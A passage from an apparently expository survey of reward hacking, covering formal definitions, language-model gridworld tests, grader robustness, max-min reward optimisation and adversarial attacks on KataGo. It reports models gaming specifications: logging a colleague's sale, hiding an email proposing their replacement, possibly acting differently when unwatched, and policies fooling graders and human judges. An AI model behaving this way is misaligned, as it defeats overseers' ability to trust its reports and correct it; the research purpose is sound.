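This theorem appeals to those who blame the reward because hackability depends on two reward functions, an environment and a set of available policies, not on the agent's skill. Skalse and colleagues also show that any policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 0 for each action the policy might take and −1 for all others. A suitable reward therefore always exists, but writing it this way would require already knowing what the agent should do in every state. They are pessimistic about rewards for narrow tasks. A reward for washing dishes is also a proxy for everything else the agent's owner cares about, and the theorem implies that this proxy will be hackable unless it happens to be equivalent to a reward that captures all of those concerns.

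### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem's breadth makes it weaker evidence about real agents. If nearly every proxy is hackable, hackability can't explain why some agents cheat and others don't. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They report that optimising a faulty proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings that Pan and colleagues tested.

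Part of the problem is that the definition is symmetric. It treats a policy with a high proxy return and a low true return the same as one with a low proxy return and a high true return. But the second kind is often harmless, since training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. In their example, we need not worry that a robot learning to wash dishes will miss an opportunity to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that we cannot tell whether training will produce a good or bad policy just from knowing that two rewards are hackable.

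A rival definition comes closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes it from work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as how people already do the task. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

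The two definitions can disagree about the household robot. Suppose the reference policy is to clean each room on the toss of a coin, for a true return of 1.5. A robot that maximises [1, 1, 0] always cleans the attic and bedroom, for a true return of at least 2, so this proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw's sense, even though the 55 percent gamble makes it hackable in Skalse's. With [1, 0, 0], a robot that cleans only the attic gets a true return of 1, so hacking is possible under both definitions. If we take human players as the reference for CoastRunners and finishing the race as the true reward, the circling boat also counts as hacking under both. Laidlaw's definition still puts the fault in the proxy, but the test is how badly the optimised policy does, rather than whether the proxy ranks any two policies in the wrong order.

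### Language models in the gridworlds

The agents of 2017 learned only from the reward. A language model starts with a lot of information about what people want, so it might recognise that a boat race is a race. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests this by turning the gridworlds into text. The model receives the board as characters, reasons about it and chooses one of the four moves. The prompt gives the model's symbol on the board and the available moves, but no goal, reward or safety rule. Çağatan and Zhao left these out partly so that models would not recognise the tests from their training data.

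In the first test, four finished models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each of the nine environments. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. In one environment, called absent supervisor, the shortest way to the goal crosses a tile that takes 30 points off the observed reward, but only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The hidden performance function always subtracts the 30 points. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of observed reward and 13.39 of hidden reward, and the other three models showed similar gaps.

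Çağatan and Zhao count this as specification gaming that arises without any training on the task, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that the models preferred the shorter route whether or not the supervisor was present. A model that always crosses the tile escapes the penalty in about half of its episodes, so its observed reward should exceed its hidden reward by about 15 points, which is roughly what happened. Nobody had told the models that crossing the tile carried a penalty, so they had no reason to go around it and no way to know that they could avoid the penalty when the supervisor was absent.

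The boat race results are also hard to read as gaming. In one run, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, just as A2C and Rainbow did. But all four models had a higher average hidden reward than observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and averaged 48.42 hidden points and 24.07 observed points. The Instruct version averaged −9.06 hidden points, which rose to 21.96 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. They argue that an unclear task was not the main problem, because the Thinking version did much better without any instructions. But stating the goal still raised the Instruct version's average by 31 points, and the remaining gap could be due to a lack of ability as easily as a tendency to exploit the reward.

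Even good scores can mislead. In an environment that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward of 41.27. It had walked into the tile that switches it off because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

The second half of the study is a better test, because here the reward did shape the behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using GRPO, a method that samples several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that receive more reward than the others. They trained the models only on observed reward. The results for the two largest models were as follows.

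| Environment and model | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 → about 40 | −62.5 → about 25 |
| Boat race, 7 billion | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat race, 14 billion | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |

The post-training figures in the first row cover two of three runs because the third stalled. Çağatan and Zhao also had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments early because of their cost. Training raised both rewards from very low levels, but it raised the observed reward more, opening a gap that had barely existed before. In the boat race, every model settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

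In the absent supervisor environment, a model that always takes the short way should average about 28 observed points and 13 hidden points, which is close to the 7-billion-parameter model's result. A model that takes the long way when watched and the short way when unwatched should average a little over 40 and 25, which is close to the 14-billion-parameter model's result. If the larger model did behave this way, it had learned to distinguish between being watched and unwatched, a distinction that the observed reward contains and the designers wanted it to ignore.

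Çağatan and Zhao instead think the models fail because they are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once, and then lock into it before they discover the safe policy. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding more varied output, but none of these worked in the specification problems where they tried them. However, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 observed points for driving laps and about 22 for dithering, so a model that discovered the lap would have gained almost nothing by switching. Likewise, when the supervisor is absent, the short way earns more observed reward than the long way. More exploration can't teach a model to prefer a policy that its reward doesn't favour, so these results fit the view that the reward is at fault better than they fit Çağatan and Zhao's explanation.

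The robustness problems provide a comparison, because in them the reward is not at fault. In the lava world, where the two rewards agree, the same training method succeeded with models of every size, which is the pattern that Leike and colleagues predicted. The pattern did not hold on an island where the agent must reach a goal without touching water. Most models learned to walk into the water, because drowning ends the episode and stops the loss of a point per step. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points, so the reward gave agents an incentive to become more robust, but they failed to learn. Only one of all the runs, with the 14-billion-parameter model, came near the maximum.

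### Cheating where no reward is paid

Blaming the reward works well when an agent learns from a fixed function and we can see both the function and what it left out. It explains less about task gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* counts cheating as task gaming whether or not a training reward encouraged it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested finished models, which were no longer being trained on any reward. In one setting, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter. It has too few valid sales to meet its quota, but it can make up the difference by logging a colleague's sale as its own. In another, an email assistant has to mark each message as worth reading or not, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers checked whether it hid this message more often than a similar one about a different product.

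Every leading model tested gamed its specification in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. All of them faced the same instructions and loopholes, so something about the models, not the specification alone, must explain why some cheated more than others.

A defender of the view can reply that the difference comes from rewards the models received earlier, in training. This is sometimes right. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes code for particular test cases at least partly because training had rewarded it for doing so. But a faulty reward is not the only possible cause. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout report that a model can become more prone to reward hacking even when every outcome in its training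 data is labelled correctly. They produced the effect with a form of context distillation, which trains a model to keep behaving as it did under certain instructions after they are removed.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the correct answers. In an analysis added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and in 32 percent the model stated an intention to pass the tests. The model may have learned to think about tests even though its final answers were honest. We could still say that the specification was at fault, since it checked the answers and not the reasoning. But if we count every influence on training as part of the specification, then any bad behaviour proves that the specification was bad, and the view becomes uninformative. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of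 the specification. By that standard, the specification was also at fault when an agent trained on only one map of the lava world fell into the lava. This would erase the distinction that Leike and colleagues drew.

Agents can also misrank plans when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers agents that plan using an internal model of their environment. If that model is inaccurate, the agent may rank a plan above one that is actually better, and so choose the worse plan. This is the same mathematical reversal as in Skalse's definition, but the error is in the agent's model. The paper proves that for any such case we could construct a second reward function that forms a hackable pair with the first. A reversal in the rankings therefore doesn't by itself show that the designers chose the wrong reward.

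A faulty reward need not lead to hacking if the agent allows for the possibility that the reward is wrong. Leike and colleagues considered the objection that it is unfair to judge agents by a function they can't see. They answered that designers should want agents to follow the spirit of an objective because objectives are so often misspecified. They also described a method that had shown promise on toy problems, in which the agent treats its stated reward as evidence about the true one and becomes cautious where that evidence is ambiguous. Other methods, such as the one in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare the agent for the worst case among many plausible rewards. If one agent can avoid hacking a faulty reward by allowing for the fault, the reward only partly explains why another agent hacks it.

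## The view that the grader must withstand the agent as an adversary

Blaming the reward works best when the grader computes exactly what its designers specified. The scoring code in CoastRunners counted points correctly, and the mistake was to train on points. But many graders are neural networks that predict how people would judge an agent's work, and their predictions can be wrong. If such a network gives gibberish a high mark, training has exposed an error in the network's predictions, since nobody asked for gibberish. On this view, reward hacking is a failure of the grader's adversarial robustness.

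### An attacker without intent

Training searches for behaviour that scores highly, so even a grader's rare mistakes can matter a great deal. Suppose a grader gives top marks to 1 in 100 worthless answers, and a search tries 100 worthless answers and keeps the one with the highest mark. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the search finds at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 1,000 answers, it is more than 99.99 percent. The grader's accuracy on typical answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that a search selects.

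Reinforcement learning finds mistakes more efficiently than this, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and then tries variations on it. The policy therefore affects the grader much as an attacker would, without intending to deceive it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that many algorithms for fooling neural networks are much simpler than the networks they fool.

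In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker edits the input directly, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph. An agent usually can't do this to its grader. As Leike and colleagues explain, it has to find a way to bring about a misleading sequence of observations in its environment. For example, a robot can't choose the pixels that its grader's camera records, but it can put its hand where it seems to be holding an object. The FAR.AI essay mentions a case in which an agent learned a trick of this kind during training and fooled human judges.

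This restriction gives the grader some protection, since a picture that would fool it does no harm if no sequence of actions can produce that picture. The protection weakens as agents become more capable and their environments more complex. It hardly exists for a language model whose grader reads only its answers, because the model can write any text. The essay reports that reward models for language gave high marks to gibberish even when developers kept updating them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the model they started with. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

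Leike and colleagues also give a reason to worry more about the grader than about the policy. Both can fail in unfamiliar situations, but developers can sometimes use a working reward model to retrain the policy, which they can't do with a broken one. They don't think exploitation is inevitable, and they cite successful training on learned rewards in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated movement tasks. A flawed grader can therefore still be good enough for a particular agent and task.

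### When one model checks another

The FAR.AI essay extends this argument from reward models to most plans for making advanced AI safe. It distinguishes the *main system*, which acts in the world, from *helpers*, models that developers use to train or check it. If the main system can exploit a helper, the helper may reward behaviour it should correct or approve a system it should reject.

The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. Its ability depends on its computing power and how much it can learn about the helper. FAR.AI rated five kinds of scheme on both ability and incentive, and presented the ratings as subjective.

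| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification through copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

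The first two schemes are the riskiest because the helper supplies the training signal. Scalable oversight is meant to stop the main system from tricking people, but it doesn't help if the same behaviour fools both the people and the models that assist them.

An auditing tool, such as one that inspects a network's inner workings, is safer because its verdict doesn't feed directly into training. But the verdict still has some indirect influence. According to the essay, a laboratory whose expensive model fails a check would probably rather change the training process and try again than abandon the model. If developers repeat this until a model passes, they are running another search over candidates, this time by hand, and may select one that fools the check.

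The argument depends on helpers being vulnerable. The essay's evidence for this comes mostly from image classifiers, which researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to protect. One of the best defences in 2023 guaranteed 77.8 percent accuracy against very small changes to a picture, while the best undefended classifier reached 91.0 percent on unaltered pictures. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people, the guarantee fell to 54.6 percent. FAR.AI guessed that adversarial robustness had a 20 percent chance of being solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45 percent chance of being solved afterwards, and a 35 percent chance of never being solved. It also acknowledged that most of the research concerned settings very different from those that matter for training advanced AI.

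A grader may also need less than full robustness. In the essay's example, a self-driving car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing. Its flawed reward model also gives it 3 points for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker with stickers could make the car late, but the flaw gives the car no reason to crash. A useful robustness criterion for graders could therefore allow small mistakes and rule out only those that reward serious harm.

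### Whether human feedback can keep up

Critics of this argument agree that training will exploit a reward model that never changes, but they deny that developers need a robust one. When the policy finds an exploit, human reviewers see the resulting behaviour in samples and mark it down. Developers then update the reward model, and that exploit stops working. Other exploits remain, but the reward model only has to be accurate about what the current policy does, and only until the next update. Poor robustness therefore lowers *sample efficiency*, meaning that developers need more human judgements to reach the same result. The critics expect sample efficiency to improve as models grow.

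Leike and colleagues support part of this. The Atari agent exploited a reward model that was frozen, so new feedback could not correct it. They recommend collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that the user can spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model.

Defenders of the robustness view accept that enough rounds of feedback could produce an accurate reward model, but argue that the number of rounds could be enormous. The number is modest if each correction teaches the reward model a general lesson, but could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. People would then be doing nearly all the grading themselves, and the reward model would be of little use. *Adversarial training*, which deliberately trains a model on examples that fool it, makes models harder to fool but still leaves them vulnerable, which suggests that this danger is real. Feedback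 that happens to include some exploits is unlikely to do better than training designed to find them.

The defenders also think more feedback will be needed over time. A little reinforcement learning may be enough to bring out a skill that a language model has already learned from human writing. Teaching it to do something better than any person can may take far more training, and people can't review enough of that training to correct the reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. Reviewers may also be fooled, in which case more feedback teaches the reward model to approve of the exploit.

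The two sides also disagree about how much a temporary mistake matters. The critics think an exploited reward model mostly produces a worse product, which companies will notice early and have good commercial reasons to fix. The defenders worry about what remains in the policy after the fix. If training has rewarded an undesirable tendency, later corrections might remove it, or they might train the policy to show it only where the grader won't detect it.

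One response to this worry, from the FAR.AI essay, is to periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest grader. The final policy would then not have learned from exploits that people had since caught, though it could still learn from those that nobody had caught. Developers could also compare the policies trained with the older and newer graders, since a large difference might reveal an exploit. The retraining would take more computing power.

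### Agents that plan and agents that imitate

How robust a grader needs to be also depends on how a system uses it. Some agents have a built-in grader, a value function that estimates how good an outcome would be. They use a model to predict the results of their actions and search for the plan with the highest estimated value. If the value function overrates some bad outcomes, this search will tend to find them, just as a search through 1,000 answers finds a grader's rare mistakes. The search runs every time the agent makes a decision, so exploitation can continue after training.

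A system that only imitates people does no such search. It does what a person would probably do, and people's ordinary actions are not selected for their effect on a flawed value function. The FAR.AI essay makes a similar point about training. An imitator learns to match a set of demonstrations, and the closest it comes to reward hacking is overfitting to them, which is fairly harmless. The drawback, according to the essay, is that imitation stops at roughly human performance. Developers who want better performance usually add reinforcement learning, which reintroduces the search.

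One reasonable objection to this account of planning is that an agent can choose how to plan, so it need not consider every possible plan and accept whichever scores highest. For example, an agent that wants diamonds and has learned to get them by studying geology has no obvious reason to look for fake stones that its value function would mistake for diamonds. Training rewarded it for thinking about where diamonds form, but never for thinking about flaws in its own judgement.

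The usual answer is that the agent can find flaws without looking for them. In a new environment, it might become easy to make a kind of fake diamond that was impossible to make during training. A search for easy ways to get diamonds would then come across the fake, and the value function would rate it highly. This is more likely the more widely the agent searches and the more the new environment differs from training, so a planner that stays close to familiar methods needs less robustness.

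### How often reward models make mistakes

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current reward models prefer a flawed answer to a good one. Its test, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs of answers and covers 13 patterns of reward hacking. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce one specific flaw, such as unsupported authority, a missing step of reasoning or the removal of necessary caveats. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers were on average only 1 percent longer than the good ones, so a reward model would gain little by favouring length. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test and included well-written answers to the wrong question.

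Liu and colleagues tested eight openly available reward models on 967 held-out pairs of answers. The models preferred the flawed answer, or scored both the same, in 16 to 32 percent of pairs. Some patterns were much harder than others. One model with 3 billion parameters chose correctly in only 21 percent of the pairs that tested for missing caveats, where guessing would give 50 percent. Larger models were not consistently more accurate, as the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

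These results show that the graders make plenty of exploitable mistakes, but they don't measure worst-case performance, because nobody searched for answers that would fool each grader. A policy in training does search for such answers, so it could find ones that fool the grader far more reliably. But it might never produce the legal mistakes in this test, because it can only exploit flaws in answers that it is reasonably likely to write.

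HARVE is also the name of the repair that Liu and colleagues propose. A reward model of this type turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes a score from a second list, w, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For each pattern on which a model did badly, they took the pairs that fooled it and averaged the difference between h for the flawed answer and h for the good one. This gives a direction that represents what the model wrongly rewards. They then changed w by the formula

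w_new = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w that lies along these directions and α sets the strength of the edit. This requires no further training of the network.

Liu and colleagues report that the edit improved accuracy on the targeted patterns by an average of 21.1 percentage points, although their results for the individual models average about 24. The edit worked better than their attempts to fix the same problems by further training. After the edit, the models chose correctly in 79 to 92 percent of pairs with the targeted patterns. On the other patterns, five models improved and three became slightly worse.

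The edited models still made mistakes in at least 8 percent of pairs on the patterns that the edit was designed to fix. The edit may also create new weaknesses. When α is 1, it removes the model's preference along the chosen directions, and when α is larger, it reverses that preference. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so every edited model penalises features that it used to reward. If one of these features is a lack of caveats, a policy might learn to add needless caveats. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models to train a policy, which would be the real test of whether the models had become more robust.

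### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Instead of repairing the grader, designers can assume that it is wrong and choose a policy that does reasonably well whatever the mistake turns out to be. This is the approach of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The designers have a proxy R̃ and, as in Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, a reference policy π_ref. They don't know the true reward, but they assume that its correlation with R̃ is r in the situations that the reference policy meets. The aim is to find

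max_π min_R J(π, R)

where the minimum covers every reward function R that has this correlation with R̃. For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function under which the policy does worst. The designers then choose the policy whose worst result is best. The paper sets the correlation at exactly r. Allowing higher correlations as well would give the same worst case for any policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy on the proxy.

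The inner minimum has an exact formula. If we rescale all the rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst result for policy π is

W(π) = r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

Here p is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. For a single choice of action, we find χ² by squaring the policy's probability for each action, dividing by the reference policy's probability for the same action, adding these up and subtracting 1. χ² is large when the policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does.

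Suppose a reference chatbot writes polished answers one time in eight, curt answers one time in eight and ordinary answers the rest of the time. The rescaled proxy gives these answers 2, −2 and 0 points, and r is 0.6. Only two reward functions are then possible.

| Kind of answer | Proxy reward | First possible true reward | Second possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 2 | −0.19 | 2.59 |
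| Ordinary | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| Curt | −2 | −2.59 | 0.19 |

Policy A always writes polished answers. Its proxy reward is 2 and its χ² is 7, so its worst result is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × √3, or about −0.19. Policy B writes polished answers a quarter of the time and ordinary answers otherwise. Its proxy reward is 0.5 and its χ² is 0.25, so the second term is zero and its result is 0.3 whichever reward is the true one. The max-min rule therefore favours B, whereas training on the proxy alone would favour A, which might do worse than the reference chatbot's average of 0.

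If the true reward has the assumed correlation, W(π) is a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward in situations that the reference policy never reaches, so the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily low there, and a good max-min policy will avoid those situations.

The paper compares this method with ORPO, an earlier one from Laidlaw and colleagues. ORPO maximises the proxy minus a penalty for any departure from the reference policy. The max-min formula subtracts p² inside the penalty, so it penalises only the part of the departure that the proxy doesn't account for.

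The five test environments involve controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, regulating a patient's blood sugar, watering tomatoes in a gridworld and training a language model on human feedback. In the last, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scores 0 on every measure below.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
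|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood sugar | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.54 | −1.71 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies had a better worst case in all five environments, as expected since they are trained for this, but earned less true reward in three. They succeeded most clearly in the pandemic environment, where the max-min policy improved on the reference policy in both proxy and true reward. ORPO raised the proxy reward there but earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. In the tomato environment, a version of ORPO that estimated departures from the reference policy more accurately had a worst case of −1.09, better than the max-min policy's. However, that figure excludes situations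 the reference policy never reached, and this version of ORPO entered them more often.

Every worst case in the table is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference policy. The results also depend heavily on the choice of r. In the traffic environment, max-min policies beat the reference policy when r was 0.3 or 0.4, but did worse at 0.1, 0.2 and every setting from 0.5 to 0.8. The paper uses 0.3 because it gave the best worst case, which designers can calculate without knowing the true reward. That rule worked well here, but instead of writing a correct reward, designers have to judge how wrong the reward might be.

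### Adding more graders

Developers who can't perfect one grader might combine several, such as a test suite, a learned judge and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. If each of three graders wrongly approves 1 in 100 worthless answers, and their mistakes are independent, all three approve only 1 in a million. A search through 1,000 worthless answers would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding one that passes all three.

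But training now rewards the policy for satisfying all three, so together they form a new, larger reward function that is still imperfect. If their mistakes were independent, a search through a million answers would have a 63 percent chance of fooling them all. The real chance may be much higher, because independence is unlikely. The FAR.AI essay notes that inputs that fool one model often fool others. It recommends combining checks that work in very different ways, and keeping any that aren't needed for training away from the main system.

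The policy also has more information to learn from than the graders do. It can make as many attempts as its developers can afford to run, and it receives a score for each one. The graders can learn what people want only from a limited supply of human judgements. Training the graders against the policy helps them keep up, but someone still has to decide whether an unusual solution is a clever answer or an exploit, and sometimes nobody has thought about the question before.

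This brings the view closer to the view that the reward is at fault. A combination of graders that can still be fooled is a proxy that differs from the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that nearly every such proxy is hackable in their formal sense. The policy maximises the reward it receives, whether the gap between proxy and true reward came from a designer who chose the wrong objective or from a network that misjudged an answer.

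The adversarial view is still the better guide for developers. They should test a grader by searching for answers that fool it, since a random sample will miss most of the ones that training would find. The grader doesn't have to be perfect if developers make exploits harder to find than honest solutions, for example by setting tasks that are possible and letting the agent report any that aren't. But whether a grader meets this standard also depends on the agent. A more capable agent may find both honest solutions and exploits more easily, so developers have to test the grader again whenever they train a stronger agent.

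## The view that the agent itself fails a robustness test

As Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. The proxy reward R̃ is therefore the same as the true reward R, and the rules settle who has won, so neither the reward nor the grader can explain a Go program's loss. Yet Go programs far stronger than any human lose games that an amateur could have saved. An agent can evidently have a defect of its own, however high its average score. On this view, an agent that exploits a faulty reward has a similar defect.

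### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, the program that Tseng and colleagues study, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible replies. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

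Tseng and colleagues estimate playing strength in Elo points, a rating that predicts how often one player beats another. When they wrote, the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. They put a KataGo network from December 2023 at 3,951 with only 64 visits, and a version they had trained further at 5,017 with 4,096 visits. By the usual Elo formula, the highest-rated human would win about one game in 700 against the further-trained version.

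A much weaker player can beat a superhuman Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72 percent when it used 10 million. Training the adversary took about a tenth of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary is poor at ordinary Go and loses to human amateurs.

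The adversary learned by playing against a copy of KataGo that did not adapt. It could check what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. The researchers first set KataGo to search very little, then increased its search as the adversary improved.

The adversary wins with a *cyclic attack*. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround that group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring at once. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

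### Human-robustness, clause by clause

Researchers who test image classifiers often define robustness as resistance to very small changes in the pixels. Go has no equally obvious standard, so Tseng and colleagues propose three, which they think could also apply to other AI agents.

Human-robustness addresses the worry that an AI system may fail where people would succeed. Roughly, a human-robust system does better in its worst case than a person does on average. In the full definition, an omniscient observer picks points at which a person H with ordinary skill makes some decisions in place of a system S in an environment E. S is human-robust in E if no choice of points would let H, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than S would get alone.

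The timing of the handover matters, so the observer chooses when H steps in, and H then has to find the right move. If H chose when to step in, H would need to predict the system's failures or play better than the system throughout, which no amateur could do against KataGo. If H could look back from the end of the game, H would know when to step in but would also have seen what went wrong, and so would know more than an ordinary player.

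"Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it describes someone with normal knowledge of a field who is not a genius. Evaluators can make the test easier or harder to pass by choosing a different person as the standard. For instance, a system might be robust by the standard of amateurs but not by that of professionals or world champions.

H has to do better *consistently* because anyone can make the right choice by luck. Evaluators can set a probability that H must reach. H also has to do better *intentionally*. Some Go beginners rush to capture stones that their opponent can't save anyway. This wastes moves, but it may happen to remove stones that an adversary needed for an attack. The beginners lose this protection once they learn that they needn't capture those stones. Dropping "intentionally" would give a stronger form of robustness, since the system would then have to match people's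 lucky habits too.

What counts as a *substantially* better outcome depends on the setting. In Go, the clearest standard is a win instead of a loss. A stricter standard would also count any improvement by H of more than, say, 5 points in the final score.

The environment has to be specified because no practical system could be human-robust in every environment. Tseng and colleagues imagine an all-powerful opponent that beats the program but resigns at the first sign of human intervention. A person would always do better against that opponent, however good the program was. For their Go experiments, E is the set of opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing power and the same access to KataGo's network that the original adversary had.

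### Two criteria based on computing power

*Training-compute robustness* measures how expensive it is to build something that beats the system. For a policy π and a number p between 0 and 1, it is

C_p(π) = the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games

where the adversary may use no more computing power per move than π does. At p = 0.1, for example, the adversary must win 90 percent of games. Dividing C_p(π) by the compute that went into training π gives a relative version. At p = 0.5 this can never exceed 1, because anyone could train a second copy of π, which would win half its games against the first.

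Experiments can only give an upper limit on C_p(π). If researchers find an attack that takes 10 percent of the system's training compute, there may still be one that takes less, and nobody can try every way of training an adversary.

*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a system overcomes an attack as its search budget grows. Tseng and colleagues plot the system's win rate against its search budget and compare this curve with the one it produces against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. If the system needs a larger increase in search to beat the adversary than to beat this copy, it lacks inference-compute robustness.

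A program can meet one of the three criteria and fail another. For example, it might beat every known attack when it searches long enough, yet at ordinary settings make mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a good setting for achieving robustness. The adversary has only a limited set of legal moves, and a defence against it needn't make ordinary play worse. Amateurs can also learn the cyclic attack and easily explain to novices how to stop it.

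Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already introduced the first, which was to start a small fraction of its practice games from hand-written cyclic positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

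The table shows how new adversaries did against these programs. The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
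| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
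| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks that the programs had been trained on. After Wu added positions from the two adversaries that beat the December 2023 network to training, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91 percent to zero, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 percent to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained the larger cyclic attack, which beat the May 2024 network in most games.

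In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the previous round's adversary at 256 visits. The adversary then found another kind of ring. People would find the differences between these attacks minor, and a player who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited how many rounds Tseng and colleagues could run.

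The transformer result is weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to train an adversary, because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer for a relatively short time. Most of the 467 percent went into training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about another 73 percent of the transformer's own training compute, which is still substantial. But the result does make it unlikely that convolutional networks explain the weakness. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger at ordinary Go.

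More search also helped more against one attack than the other. The separately trained cyclic attack won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the defended program was fairly robust to it by the inference-compute criterion. Against the adversary from the final round, sixteen times as much search reduced the program's losses only from 59 percent to 42 percent.

### Why an amateur would have avoided the losses

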